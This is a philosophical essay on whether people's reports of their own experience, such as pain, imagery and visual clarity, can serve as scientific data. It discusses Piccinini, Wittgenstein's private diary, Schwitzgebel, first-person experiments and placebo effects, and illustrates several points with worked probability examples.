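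The philosopher David Chalmers, who doubts that physical science can fully explain experience, objects for a different reason, because he thinks a science of consciousness also has to account for the experiences themselves. Suppose scientists could fully explain why the woman with the headache says and believes that her head hurts. Dennett would consider their work finished, but Chalmers would think they still had to account for the pain itself.

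An imaginary drug removes people's belief that they are in pain but leaves the pain unchanged. Such a drug may be impossible, because being in pain and believing that one is may always go together. In that case, scientists lose nothing by collecting data about belief. But if the drug is possible, patients who took it would not complain of pain, and researchers who recorded only beliefs would mistake it for a painkiller.

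### The person as a measuring instrument

Piccinini views a person in a psychology experiment as an instrument that measures herself. She responds to her own state and produces a reading, by speaking or by pressing a button, and a scientist records the reading and works out what it indicates. On this view, the state is private in the sense that nobody else has it, but the data are as public as any other scientific data. Piccinini thinks people who call the data private have confused them with the state, which is like confusing an entry in a physicist's notebook with the temperature of a gas.

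Chalmers replied in the same discussion that scientists often use "data" for the thing they are measuring, and that this does no harm. He also said that "private" can mean two things. If private data are data that a person can't communicate, then first-person data are public. If they are data that she knows directly and others know only indirectly, then first-person data are private, but he doesn't think this prevents scientists from using them. He and Piccinini disagree less on this point than the tone of their exchange suggests.

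Piccinini counts a method as public if different investigators can apply it to the same questions and get the same data. He tests this definition on a hard case, Descriptive Experience Sampling, which the psychologist Russell Hurlburt developed with colleagues. A volunteer carries a device that beeps at random times during the day. At each beep she writes down what she was experiencing just before it, and the next day an investigator questions her about her notes. To limit mistakes, investigators ask only about brief, specific moments, and they don't ask what caused the experience. Any trained investigator can interview the same volunteer about a moment, even though nobody can repeat it and nobody else had the experience.

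Hurlburt and a sceptic, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, used this method to interview a woman they call Melanie, and they often disagreed about what had been in her mind. Piccinini says their disagreements show that they trusted the method to different degrees, and that Schwitzgebel would have got the same results as Hurlburt if he had trusted it as much and asked the same questions.

Piccinini's definition of public data seems too easy to satisfy. Several investigators could interview the same person who says she sees auras, trust her equally, and write down the same colours. By his definition, they would have public data about auras, or at least about what she sees when she looks for them. He would rightly reply that her readings match nothing else anyone has measured. But then first-person data are good or bad depending on whether they match other measurements, and being public only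 makes it possible to look for a match.

### What the readings are calibrated against

A manufacturer can calibrate a thermometer in melting ice, whose temperature she already knows. Nobody can supply a headache of known strength.

The first people to make thermometers had a similar problem. To calibrate a thermometer with melting ice, they had to know that ice always melts at the same temperature, and they couldn't check that without a thermometer they trusted. They gradually solved this by comparing different instruments and keeping the ones that agreed with each other and, roughly, with what feels hot or cold. So Goldman may be right that any validation of introspection begins in a circle, but it may still be possible to improve on the starting point. This was easier with thermometers because two of them can be tested in the same bucket of water.

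Piccinini's most detailed example of validation concerns Fran, one of Hurlburt's volunteers. Hurlburt concluded from her descriptions that she could have as many as ten mental images at once, that they lasted for hours or days, and that nothing she saw or imagined stood out as a figure against a background. He predicted that ambiguous pictures, such as the one most people see alternately as a vase and as two faces, would not switch back and forth for her, and she confirmed this. Piccinini adds that Fran used to watch three televisions at once, and could count money while taking part in one conversation and listening to another. She had symptoms of borderline personality disorder, and when they improved, her experiences became simpler and she began to notice figures and backgrounds.

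The test with ambiguous pictures is less independent than it looks because it compares one of Fran's reports with another. Only she can say whether the vase turned into faces. Even so, if she had been making up the images, she would also have had to work out what they implied about the vase, and most people wouldn't think of that. Others can check the facts about the televisions, but these show only that she could divide her attention, which someone might do without having ten pictures in mind.

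Physical measures give a cleaner comparison. In some experiments on binocular rivalry, the two pictures drift in opposite directions, and the volunteer's eyes tend to follow the one she sees. Suppose her button presses match her eye movements ten times out of ten. The chance of each match might be 90% if she reports faithfully and 50% if she presses at random. The likelihood ratio is then (0.9/0.5)¹⁰, or about 357, so her presses almost certainly follow something in her that also moves her eyes.

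The ten matches don't show that an experience moved the volunteer's eyes and finger. If an unconscious process moved both, ten matches would be just as likely, so the likelihood ratio between the two explanations would be 1. Researchers rely on earlier volunteers' reports for their assumption that the eyes follow what a person sees, which is the circularity Goldman objected to.

Feest (2012), in *Phenomenal Experiences, First-Person Methods, and the Artificiality of Experimental Data*, agrees with Piccinini that reports are public but is less confident that public methods can show them to be true. For many purposes this doesn't matter, and she thinks that scientists who study perception rarely worry about it. Around 1910 the psychologist Max Wertheimer showed people two flashes of light in different places. When the flashes were 200 milliseconds apart, people saw the lights alternate, and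 at 30 milliseconds they saw both at once. At about 60 milliseconds they saw a light move across, or saw movement without anything that moved. Any laboratory can check how the reports depend on the timing, and it would be odd to tell the volunteers that they hadn't really seen movement.

Consistent results can still mislead. Feest contrasts Wertheimer's school with psychologists in the tradition of Wilhelm Wundt, who presented isolated stimuli and got equally consistent reports of simple sensations such as "red" or "bright". The Wundtians believed that all perception consists of such elements. Wertheimer's side replied that the elements appeared only because of how the experiments were set up. Feest argues that the reports could not settle the dispute, because each side had built its assumptions into its experiments. When every volunteer follows the same instructions, any bias they introduce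 is a shared fault, like the one that made the French confirmations of N-rays worth so little, and recruiting more volunteers does not remove it.

Ruth Millikan's deeper objection, as Piccinini and Maley (2014) report it in *From phenomenology to the self-measurement methodology of first-person data*, is that we have no way to check that our ideas about experience are about anything at all. The properties we think our experiences have may be like phlogiston, the substance that chemists once believed burning materials gave off. Chemists could agree on what things weighed before and after burning, even though phlogiston did not exist. *Developing Dark Pessimism Towards the Justificatory Role of Introspective Reports* is nearly as pessimistic. It treats reports as measurements, as Piccinini does, but concludes that basic problems of method will stop the reports from resolving the long-standing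 debates about consciousness.

Anna-Mari Rusanen, another participant in the discussion of *First-person Data vs. Sense Data*, argued that a report informs others only if they can understand what the speaker means, and that they can't if her words refer to something only she can observe. One reply is that children learn to say "it hurts" when they have grazed a knee and an adult can see the graze. That gives the phrase a public use and a first, rough calibration. The reply works less well for "my images have no background", because nobody learns to say that in a situation where others can see what is being described.

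Piccinini, quoted in *The Unreliability of Introspection*, suggests that scientists could instead identify the brain mechanisms that generate reports and find out how they go wrong. Similarly, engineers trust a pressure gauge partly because they know how its spring works. Understanding the mechanisms could expose bad reports, for example by showing that a volunteer's answers depended on the wording of the question and not on anything that happened to her before she heard it. It wouldn't answer Millikan unless scientists could also say which brain state is the pain.

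People who distrust introspection sometimes say both that psychologists can't test reports and that psychologists have shown many reports to be false. *Could Introspection Be Unreliable* points out the tension between these charges. They are compatible only if they apply to different claims. Nisbett and Wilson could show that people were wrong about the causes of their judgements because an experimenter can vary those causes, but this isn't evidence that anyone has misreported a pain.

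Calibration is also better at showing changes within one person than differences between people. Suppose a patient rates her pain at 7 before a dose of a drug and at 3 afterwards, and her ratings of heat on her skin rise and fall with the temperature. This is good evidence that her pain has eased, because both ratings come from the same person using the same scale, however unusual her use of it. If one patient says 7 and another says 5, it is much less clear who is worse off. One of them might feel everything half as strongly as the other but give numbers twice as high for the same feeling, and no test with heat would reveal it. Randomised trials avoid this problem by comparing large groups, in which people who favour high numbers should be about equally common.

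Schwitzgebel thinks the dispute over whether methods that rely on reports of experience are public or private makes no practical difference, since he can't find a study that Goldman would permit and Dennett would forbid. Piccinini disagrees. If first-person data were private, he argues, scientists could reject a report only when the person contradicted herself. Hurlburt's volunteers often contradict themselves, and the sensible response is to question them further. Piccinini also criticises a well-known 2002 experiment that related brain activity to volunteers' descriptions of their experience, because the published paper omitted how many people had classified the descriptions and whether they knew the hypothesis.

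These complaints are reasonable, but Goldman's position still allows researchers to use two classifiers who don't know the hypothesis, and Piccinini admits that scientists who call their data private often carry out the usual checks anyway. The more practical worry is that researchers seldom make the full comparison. In the review of 53 papers, no study scored highly on all three of detailed reports, brain recordings and behavioural measurements.

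### Changing places over a lamp and over a headache

Velmans thinks the whole problem comes from a mistaken picture of what experimenters do. Suppose a volunteer looks at a lamp and describes it while an experimenter watches the lamp and her brain. By convention, the experimenter is making public observations and the volunteer is having private experiences. If they then turn their heads, so that he attends only to the lamp and describes it while she watches the lamp and his brain, the same convention reverses their roles, although the lamp looks just as it did before. Velmans calls this absurd. Psychologists used to swap roles in actual experiments. Edward Titchener's laboratory manual of 1901 told students to do every two-person experiment twice, with the observer and the experimenter changing places.

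Velmans concludes that observations and experiences do not differ in kind. No two observations are identical, even when the same person looks twice, so scientists count an observation as repeated when they judge it similar enough to an earlier one. His formula for the empirical method treats experimenters and subjects alike: if observers E₁ to Eₙ (or subjects S₁ to Sₙ) carry out procedures P₁ to Pₙ under conditions O₁ to Oₙ, they should observe (or experience) result R.

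One of his examples is a pattern of squares whose straight edges look bent. Anyone can repeatedly confirm that an edge is straight by laying a ruler along it, and that it looks bent again when the ruler is removed. Viewers can also measure the illusion by placing the ruler outside the pattern and turning it until it looks parallel to the edge. This seems to fully answer the objection that science can't study how things look.

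The exchange of roles does not work for a headache. The woman describes her headache while her colleague examines her, but when they change places, he has no headache to describe. If he waited until he got one, it would be a different headache. Turning their heads was enough with the lamp because it was there for both of them throughout. The exchange therefore shows that the experimenter's experience of the lamp is as private as the volunteer's, but not that a headache is as public as a lamp.

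Velmans could reply that people don't need to share a headache to establish that an anaesthetic works. It is enough that many people try it and all report that it removes their pain. He seems to be right about general claims like this one, which make up a good deal of medicine. But individual cases are still harder to check. If two people disagree about whether a lamp is on, a third can go and look, or they can use a light meter. If a woman who has taken the anaesthetic says that her head still hurts, and a colleague thinks she is pretending, a third person has nowhere to look. A thousand other people's reports of relief make it likely that the anaesthetic removed her pain too, but it may not have worked for some of them, or for her.

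In a later passage, quoted in the physics paper *Embodied observations from an intrinsic perspective can entail quantum dynamics* (2020), Velmans takes experiences to be real but considers both subjects' and experimenters' reports of them open to correction. Other people can question the woman about her headache and look for inconsistencies, but only she can compare what she said with what she feels.

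## Whether you can check a judgement about your own experience

The woman with the headache says that the pain is dull. She attends to it again, and it still seems dull. Ludwig Wittgenstein thought that attending again could not confirm such a judgement, and he used the example of a diary to explain why.

In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Wittgenstein imagines recording a recurring sensation by writing "S" in a calendar on every day that he has it. He can't define "S" in words that anyone else would understand, so he concentrates on the sensation as he writes the sign and tries to fix the connection in his memory. This works only if he later remembers the connection correctly, but he can judge what is correct only by his own impression. Whatever seems right to him will be right, so he concludes that it makes no sense to talk about "right" here.

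One memory can check another only if the second can itself be checked. A man who is unsure when his train leaves might call to mind a page of the timetable, but this is a check only because he could compare his mental picture of the page with the real one. If he could not, Wittgenstein says, he would be like someone who bought several copies of the morning paper to assure himself that what it said was true.

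The philosopher Brian Garrett, in *Wittgenstein's Private Language Arguments*, sets out the argument in three steps:

1. In any language, using a word correctly must differ from merely seeming to oneself to use it correctly.
2. In a language that only one person could ever understand, there is no such difference.
3. So there cannot be a language of that kind.

The first step is that a word has a meaning only if some ways of using it would be wrong. The diary supports the second step.

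The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on private language places the difficulty in the second step on the day the diarist first writes "S". It rejects the reading that the step is about bad memory. Many readers have taken it that way and replied that English speakers depend on their memories too. Suppose the diarist feels a tingling in his left hand and writes "S". "S" could mean any tingling, only tingling in that hand, or anything mildly unpleasant, and concentrating hard doesn't decide which. If nothing decided it on the first day, even a perfect memory of that day won't help him on the second.

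The woman's situation is different because she learned the word "headache" from other people, who would correct her if she used it for a pain in her knee. Wittgenstein's argument therefore doesn't rule out her saying truly that her head hurts. But his remark about the newspapers still applies to her, because if she has misjudged the pain because of some habit, she will probably misjudge it the same way when she attends to it again.

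### Replies to Wittgenstein

Garrett doubts the first step because "I have a headache" is meaningful, yet there seems to be no difference between having a headache and seeming to oneself to have one. Wittgenstein himself says that if a man told us he didn't know whether what he had was pain, we would think he didn't know what the word meant. Garrett also cites the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who asked whether even English passes the test. When a colleague corrects the woman's use of a word, she must hear him properly and remember what he said, so she still relies on how things seem to her.

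One could reply to Ayer that using a word correctly just is using it as other speakers do. Saul Kripke (1982) drew a similar view from Wittgenstein. The sums a person has done fit many rules besides addition, so Kripke thought no fact about her alone makes it true that she means addition by "plus". On his view, we say she does because she passes the community's tests. Garrett objects that a whole community could misuse a word, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy doubts that Wittgenstein held the view.

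Crispin Wright replies, and Garrett agrees, that the diarist could check her judgements by naming several sensations and looking for regularities among them. Suppose that S2 follows S1 within an hour 95% of the time, and occurs in only 5% of other hours. Today she is 80% sure that she has S1, but an hour passes without S2. Her odds of having been right fall from 4 to 1 to 4 × 0.05/0.95, or about 0.2 to 1. She should now think it only 17% likely that the first sensation was S1, even though it seemed to be.

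Wittgenstein could answer that she also has only her own word for the absence of S2, and that she never managed to give either sign a meaning. The second objection is serious, but the first is weaker than it looks, because her judgements about S1 and S2 can contradict each other, unlike two copies of the same newspaper. Checking one against the other is more like comparing Monday's paper with Tuesday's, which will reveal contradictions but not a mistake that the paper makes every day.

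Wittgenstein also considers a diarist who finds that a gauge shows his blood pressure rising whenever he writes "S". He can then tell without the gauge that his blood pressure is rising, and Wittgenstein says that it no longer matters whether he has recognised the sensation correctly. That is true if he only wants to know his blood pressure. But the gauge also gives him a check that the diary lacked, because he can now write "S" and see no rise. If this rarely happens, his judgements correspond to something outside them. The gauge still can't show whether the sensation feels the same each time.

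Garrett concludes that the diary argument fails, and prefers one from the philosopher John Cook, who denies that sensations are private. If a man has exactly his father's build, it would be silly to say that the two builds are similar but distinct. Cook thinks it equally silly to say this of two headaches that feel exactly alike. On his view, the woman and her colleague could have the same headache. This may be right about the word "same", but it doesn't help them check whether their headaches feel alike, because they have to rely on descriptions and can't use a tape measure as a father and son could to compare their builds.

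### Mistakes about one's own experience

None of these arguments shows how often people are wrong about what they are experiencing. Schwitzgebel (2007), in *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection*, argues that people are often badly wrong, even when they reflect calmly on a current experience.

Vision is his clearest example. Most people he asks think they see a fairly large part of their desk clearly at any one moment, but a test he takes from Dennett suggests they don't. You keep your eyes fixed on something straight ahead, hold a playing card you haven't looked at out to one side at arm's length, and move it slowly towards the centre. Most people are surprised by how close to the centre it has to be before they can tell a jack from a queen. The eye picks up fine detail only in an area one or two degrees wide, about the width of a thumbnail at arm's length.

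Schwitzgebel suspects that people misjudge their visual experience because of how they check it. Someone who wonders whether the stapler on her desk looks clear glances at it and finds that it does. She then glances at the pen. After several glances, she concludes that everything on the desk looks clear at once. More glances would not reveal her mistake, because each one brings the thing she is asking about into focus.

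Strictly, the card test measures what people can identify, not how things look to them. Schwitzgebel accepts this, and allows that background knowledge might sharpen a person's experience beyond what her eyes pick up. If looking clear just means being able to pick out edges and patterns, the test is enough. Otherwise, she also has to hold her eyes still and notice how blurred the card looks.

His example about emotion is less convincing. His wife says he seems angry about having to do the dishes again. He reflects sincerely, finds no anger, and later decides she was right, as she usually is. Her reading of his face is good evidence that he was angry, but weaker evidence that he *felt* angry and overlooked the feeling, because people can perhaps be angry without feeling it. He raises this possibility but has no test that would rule it out.

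Schwitzgebel grants that some judgements are hard to get wrong, such as the judgement that you are experiencing red while looking at a bright red object in good light. Giustina and Kriegel (2017), in *Fact-Introspection, Thing-Introspection, and Inner Awareness*, also warn against confusing two kinds of introspection, awareness of an experience and awareness *that* the experience has some feature. A woman could be fully aware of her blurred view of the stapler and still judge that the view was clear. Schwitzgebel's examples might therefore not count against the first kind of introspection, but she can only report her judgement to other people.

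Psychological tests have supported some reports of fleeting thoughts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010) describes an experiment by Hamilton and Sanford, who showed people pairs of letters such as MO and RP and asked whether each pair was in alphabetical order. Afterwards, some people said they had run through part of the alphabet in their heads, and others said they had just known. Those who reported running through more letters had taken longer to answer, while those who said they had just known had answered quickly, however far apart the letters were. The participants presumably weren't timing themselves, so their reports could easily have failed to match their response times.

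### The dispute over imageless thought

Someone asked to name a French river may say "the Loire" without first noticing any picture or sound in her mind. At the start of the twentieth century, Oswald Külpe's school in Würzburg held that such thoughts really do occur without images, and Edward Titchener's followers in the United States disagreed. Angell wrote in *Imageless Thought* (1911) that a considerable party of psychologists believed much of our thinking had no discernible images. In 1913 the behaviourist John Watson gave disputes like this as a reason to abandon introspection, and predicted that psychologists who kept it would still be divided in two hundred years.

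Later writers have often treated the episode as proof that introspection is unreliable. They also cite the laboratories' counts of distinguishable sensations, which were more than 44,435 for Titchener's and fewer than 12,000 for Külpe's. Ramm (2018), in *First-Person Experiments*, traced these figures to their source and found that the smaller total leaves out smells, for which the source gives no number. Only two of the counts seemed directly comparable to him. Both laboratories found four tastes, and their counts of musical tones, 11,600 and 11,063, differed by about 5%.

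The volunteers may also have agreed about imageless thought. Christopher Monson and Russell Hurlburt argued this in a 1993 chapter, *A Comment to Suspend the Introspection Controversy*. As Ramm reports their argument, volunteers in the different laboratories gave very similar descriptions, and the disagreement arose because the psychologists classified these descriptions differently to suit their own theories.

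This is plausible, but it rests on one short review by people with a stake in the answer. Hurlburt's volunteers had reported thoughts without words or images, and the chapter was meant to persuade readers not to dismiss his findings. A blog post, also called *Imageless Thought*, criticizes the review as neither scholarly nor theoretically deep and invites someone to test it against the historical record.

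Even if Monson and Hurlburt are right, the volunteers' agreement couldn't settle the question. Suppose a volunteer said she was aware of something vague just before the word came. One psychologist could call it a very faint image, another could say it was no image at all, and they had no experiment that could show which of them was wrong.

The early psychologists did much better on other subjects. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they obtained repeatable results on how colours vary in hue, saturation and lightness, on the faintest stimulus people notice, and on the smallest difference they can detect. An experimenter can make a light slightly brighter and ask whether it looks different, but nobody knew how to adjust the imagery in a thought this way.

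### First-person experiments

*Naive Introspection in the Philosophy of Perception* (Ramm, 2021) separates introspective access from introspective method, and argues that philosophers today often ignore worries about method that psychologists raised a century ago. A person can have access to an experience without knowing how to collect good data about it. Ramm proposes that people experiment on their own experience.

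In a first-person experiment, as Ramm defines it, someone intervenes on a person's experience by changing some conditions while holding others fixed, and the person judges the resulting experience. She can also intervene on her own experience. Picturing a house and describing the picture doesn't count, because nobody has varied anything in a controlled way. Watching a meter to see whether salt water conducts electricity doesn't count either, because the judgement is about the water, not how the meter looks. Ramm also requires that the person herself make the comparison that tests the hypothesis.

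His oldest example dates from 1668. At the time, scientists believed that the place where the optic nerve enters the eye was the part most sensitive to light. The French physicist Edme Mariotte put a small white paper disc at eye level, with a larger one lower down and to the right. He closed his left eye, kept his right eye on the small disc, and walked backwards. When he was about ten feet away, the large disc vanished. He repeated the experiment with his left eye and got the same result.

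You can repeat it with a sheet of paper by drawing a small cross and, 8 cm to its right, a dot the size of a pea. If you close your left eye, look steadily at the cross with your right eye, and bring the paper slowly towards you from arm's length, the dot should vanish at roughly 30 cm and return when the paper is closer. If you then switch eyes, the dot should stay visible at every distance, because the left eye's blind spot is on the other side.

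The second half of the test makes the first much more informative. Someone who was merely tired, or who wanted to see the dot vanish, might lose sight of it with either eye. The anatomy of the eye implies that the dot will vanish with only one eye and only over a short range of distances, and you could easily have found something else.

When the dot disappears, most people see plain white paper in its place. Ramm says the white background fills the gap, while Dennett thinks the brain ignores the gap and fills in nothing. Ramm cites experiments that support filling in, but moving the paper backwards and forwards doesn't decide between the two accounts, because the paper would look white either way.

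In the Tse illusion, which the psychologist Peter Tse published in 2005, the viewer sees several overlapping grey discs that look transparent and keeps her eyes on a small square. When she shifts her attention to one of the discs without moving her eyes, it seems to darken. In a second figure, the discs lie on a black background, which removes a cue that they are transparent. All 16 of Tse's subjects reported the darkening in the first figure, and none reported it in the second.

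If the subjects had been guessing, the chance of all 16 reporting darkening in the first figure would have been about 1 in 65,000. Suggestion is a more serious worry, since people who expect a disc to darken may all say it does. But the same suggestion should have produced at least a few reports of darkening in the second figure, unless the subjects also knew that nothing was supposed to happen there. A reader who tries the illusion after reading about it knows this, so her result is weaker evidence than the subjects' results.

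Sixteen people is also a small sample. If one person in six did not see the darkening, about 5% of groups of 16 would include none of them. The experiment shows that the effect is common, but not that everybody has it.

### What manipulation and contrast add

Without a contrast, a person has to describe a single experience by itself, for example by saying how dark a disc looks. One viewer might call it silver and another light grey, and it would be hard to tell whether they disagreed. If both instead say that it got darker, they have made the same judgement without having to name the shade.

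A person who changes one thing at a time also knows when her experience should change, so she can notice if it doesn't. Holding other things fixed removes some common causes of error. In the Tse illusion, for example, keeping the eyes on the square separates attention from gaze, two things people confuse when they look around their desks.

Ramm divides introspective errors into two main sorts, failing to attend to the experience in question and lacking the right concept for it. His example of the second is novice wine tasters, who use "bitter" for sourness, acidity and the puckering effect of tannins. An experiment can supply the missing concept by producing the experience. A novice who sips lemon juice and then strong cold tea will notice two different sensations, whatever she calls them.

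People sometimes agree that two experiences differ but disagree about what the difference is. Suppose someone learns to recognise pine trees. The philosophers Susanna Siegel and Jesse Prinz both accept that her experience of pines is now different, but they disagree about whether she sees the trees *as pines* or only simpler features of what she sees have changed. Siegel defends the method of contrast partly because it relies on introspection only to detect that there is a difference.

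Ramm also makes the more controversial claim that a well-controlled experiment on oneself can be scientific before anybody else repeats it. Piccinini, who treats a person in an experiment as an instrument that someone else must read, says such solitary work is useful at best for suggesting ideas. He worries that accepting it as science would mean accepting reports from people who say they see auras. Ramm replies that a good experiment can expose a false claim to see auras without a second aura-seer. People who said they saw auras did no better than chance when researchers asked them how many people were in a completely dark room.

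This answers part of Piccinini's worry. The test needs only one aura-seer, but it also needs someone who knows how many people are in the room. Similarly, a person can find her blind spot alone, but she relies on a dot that stays on the paper whether or not she sees it. Having nothing outside the experience to compare it with seems to be a bigger problem than being alone.

### Irvine's pessimism and McKilliam's reply

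For many of their questions, scientists who study consciousness have no equivalent of the dot on paper, and the philosopher Elizabeth Irvine thinks that this will not change. In *Developing Dark Pessimism Towards the Justificatory Role of Introspective Reports*, she argues that the process by which people produce reports is too poorly understood, too complex and too easily disturbed for scientists to validate the reports as measurements. In the dispute over blindsight, for example, scientists would need to know that patients' reports are accurate before using them as evidence that the patients see nothing. Irvine expects that scientists would have to largely settle the dispute to find this out, so the reports would no longer be independent evidence.

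In *Detecting Introspective Errors in Consciousness Science*, accepted by the philosophy journal *Ergo*, McKilliam argues that scientists can escape this circle. He divides the sceptics' case into two worries. The first is the circularity that Goldman pointed out, which makes it seem odd to let other signs of experience overrule a report. The second is that when a report and a brain scan disagree, siding with either seems arbitrary, like choosing between two equally reliable friends who disagree about whether it is raining.

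His solution is a method he calls natural-kind reasoning. Scientists start by trusting reports provisionally. They look for behaviour and bodily responses that go with the reports so regularly that a common cause is the best explanation. When a report conflicts with these other signs, they ask what best explains the conflict.

He illustrates this with two buckets of water. The second feels warmer to the hand than the first, but a thermometer gives the same reading in both. If the thermometer has been reliable and nobody can find anything wrong with it, the best explanation is that the judgement made by touch is mistaken, even though people first trusted thermometers because the readings matched how warm things felt.

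His main example is mental imagery. When most people try to picture their house, they have an experience a little like faintly seeing it. Others, who have what researchers call aphantasia, say that they see nothing. For a long time, psychologists couldn't tell whether the two groups had different experiences or only described them differently. Recent experiments have found three differences:

- In binocular rivalry between a red pattern and a green one, most people are more likely to see red first if they have just pictured the red pattern. In 2018 Keogh and Pearson found almost no such effect in people with aphantasia.
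- People with aphantasia have a weaker bodily response to frightening stories, as measured by how well their skin conducts electricity. Their response to frightening pictures is normal.
- Most people's pupils respond to the brightness of what they imagine. The pupils of people with aphantasia don't, although they respond normally to real light.

The evidence is mixed. In a 2022 study, Pounder and colleagues found that people who reported little imagery still took longer to rotate a shape in their minds when the angle was larger, as other people do.

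Suppose a man reports vivid imagery but shows none of the three effects. Assume, for illustration, that 90% of people with imagery show each effect, that 20% of people without it do, and that the effects are independent. His results are then (0.8/0.1)³, or 512, times as probable if he has no imagery. Someone who initially put the odds at 50 to 1 that his report was true should now put them at about 10 to 1 that it is false. The real effects are surely less clear-cut and may not be independent, so this example exaggerates the strength of such evidence.

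The 90% and 20% would have to come from other people's reports, which seems to bring back the original circularity. But scattered mistakes in those reports would tend to make the two groups look more alike than they are, so if the tests still distinguish the groups, they could be more accurate than any one person's report. This works only for scattered mistakes, because an error that everyone made would not show up in the comparison.

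The opposite case is harder. Suppose a woman says she has no imagery but shows all three effects. She may have images that she fails to notice, or her brain may produce unconscious imagery that has the same effects. McKilliam suggests looking for a distinct group of people whose brains and behaviour show that they have only unconscious imagery. She is probably right if she clearly belongs to such a group, and probably mistaken if no such group exists. But finding a distinct group wouldn't establish that its members' imagery is unconscious, because people who had conscious images but couldn't report them might also form a group with distinctive brains.

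Blindsight raises the same difficulty. The philosopher Ian Phillips argues that the patients have poor but conscious vision that they don't acknowledge. McKilliam's method looks promising where only a few people misreport, but Irvine's pessimism is more persuasive where a whole group may be misreporting in the same way.

Scientists can already check some reports about decisions. Morris and colleagues did this in 2025 with people's choices between homes, which reveal how much weight someone gave to features such as the kitchen. But nothing comparable reveals whether a patient with blindsight has a dim visual experience.

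### Which claims pass

Suppose the woman thinks her headache gets worse when she bends down. She can test this by bending and straightening up ten times, noting how the pain changes each time. Little else changes in those few seconds, and the pain might well stay the same. If it increases every time she bends and eases every time she straightens up, she has good evidence for an experience claim about how her head feels in each position. She also has a short practice claim that other people with headaches can test.

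She knows when she is bending, so expectation might affect the result. If expectation makes her head hurt more, her claim that it hurts more is true, though she may be wrong about the cause. If expectation only makes her *say* that the pain has increased, the claim is false. She is less likely to imagine a large, sudden increase than a slight one, so she should trust the experiment more when the contrast is plain.

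Comparisons over longer periods depend on memory. Someone who says her pain is duller than it was this morning is like a man who recalls a timetable instead of looking at it. If she wrote down a rating in the morning, she can check whether she has remembered the number correctly, but not whether she is still using the scale in the same way.

Someone who says "My head hurts" uses no procedure or contrast, and hardly needs either when the pain is strong. Wittgenstein thinks that doubt makes no sense in such a case, and Schwitzgebel accepts that some experiences are too obvious to get wrong. But someone who says that her joy is located in her chest, or that she thinks without images, could be right or wrong, and so far she has no good way of finding out which.

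A practice claim is easiest to check when the result comes quickly. Someone who doesn't lose sight of the dot can measure the distance, check that she closed the correct eye, and try again within a minute, which isn't possible with practices that take years. The tablet's effect is hard to check even though it appears within hours. The woman can bend and straighten up as often as she likes, but she can't undo taking the tablet and have the same headache again. She can only compare how she felt at three o'clock with how she felt at four, and any difference might be due to the hour that passed rather than the tablet.

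## The placebo problem: feeling better and knowing why

Someone who says "I took it and felt better" makes two claims, and both can be true even if the treatment did nothing. A woman who takes tablets for a headache can be right that she took them and that the pain then eased, but she can't tell from those two facts alone what caused the relief.

Doctors have the same problem with patients who improve after a dummy treatment, such as a sugar pill. The placebo response is all the change that follows the dummy, whatever its cause. The placebo effect is the part that the dummy itself causes, for example by raising the patient's hopes. *When does the placebo effect have an impact on network meta-analysis results?* recounts that Henry Beecher collected 15 studies in 1955 and found that a placebo satisfactorily relieved 35% of 1,082 patients. That figure is a placebo response, because it includes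 patients who would have got better without the placebo. Finding out how many would require a comparison group that received no treatment. *Evidence for placebo effects on physical but not on biochemical outcome parameters* reports that Kienle and Kiene reviewed the early reports of powerful placebos in 1997 and concluded that most of the improvement had other causes.

### Five explanations besides the remedy

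Many complaints go away by themselves, and because people take remedies when they are ill, much of this recovery happens just after they have taken one. *Spontaneous improvement in randomised clinical trials* (Krogsbøll, Hróbjartsson and Gøtzsche, 2009) pooled 37 trials in which some patients got a treatment, some got a placebo and some got neither. On average, natural recovery accounted for roughly a quarter of the improvement in the treated patients, and the placebo effect for another fifth.

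Regression to the mean can produce relief even in an illness that never gets better. Suppose a man's back pain averages 5 out of 10 over the year, and the correlation between one day's pain and the next day's is 0.5. He takes a herbal remedy on a day when the pain reaches 8. If his pain varies about as much on one day as on another, the pain he should expect the next day is

5 + 0.5 × (8 − 5) = 6.5

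He should therefore expect to improve by 1.5 points without any treatment. The pain on a day of 8 usually comes partly from passing causes, such as a poor night's sleep, which only partly carry over to the next day. By the same formula, a day of 2 should be followed by a day of 3.5. But he doesn't take the remedy on good days, so he never sees his pain get worse after taking it.

If his daily pain follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 points, he will feel better on the day after an 8 about 81% of the time, so even an inert remedy would usually seem to work. Researchers can create the same illusion in a trial. In the Clearer Thinking podcast episode *Could the placebo effect be bullshit?* (2025), host Spencer Greenberg points out that a trial that admits only people above a certain depression score will disproportionately admit people who are having an unusually bad day.

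Expectation is a different sort of explanation, because the pill does cause the relief, though not through its ingredients. Greenberg imagines someone about to give a speech who fears becoming anxious on stage. If she believes a pill will prevent anxiety, she loses that fear and may really be calmer.

The last two explanations concern the patient's report. He may want to please a doctor who has worked hard to help him, and say 5 when he would otherwise have said 6. Or he may start to use the scale differently. After the worst night of pain in his life, he may rate as a 5 the pain he would have called a 7 a week earlier.

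If the man's pain eased because of natural recovery, regression to the mean or expectation, he is right that he feels better but wrong to credit the remedy. If he was being polite or had changed how he rates pain, he may not feel better at all. Several of these can happen at once, and the remedy may also have helped.

### How much one improvement is worth

Suppose that relief has a probability of 0.8 if a remedy works and 0.6 if it doesn't. The likelihood ratio of relief is then 0.8/0.6, or 1.33, so someone who was 50% sure that the remedy works should become 57% sure after feeling relief. If he feels no relief, the ratio is 0.2/0.4, or 0.5, and his confidence should fall to 33%. A single failure should therefore change his confidence more than a single success, although people rarely recommend or abandon a remedy on that basis.

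Repeating the trial helps, but only slowly. If he takes the remedy for ten separate bouts of pain and gets relief from eight of them, which is typical of a remedy that works, the combined ratio is 1.33⁸ × 0.5², or about 2.5. That would raise his confidence that the remedy works from 50% to about 71%.

Even this assumes that he knows the figure of 0.6. That figure represents how often he would feel better after taking something that he believed in but that did not work, which can differ from how often he recovers when he takes nothing. If the true figure is 0.8, relief has a likelihood ratio of 1, and a thousand cases of relief should not change his mind. He can't learn the true figure by taking the remedy every time. He would have to take a dummy on some occasions without knowing which.

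### Felt relief and measured breathing

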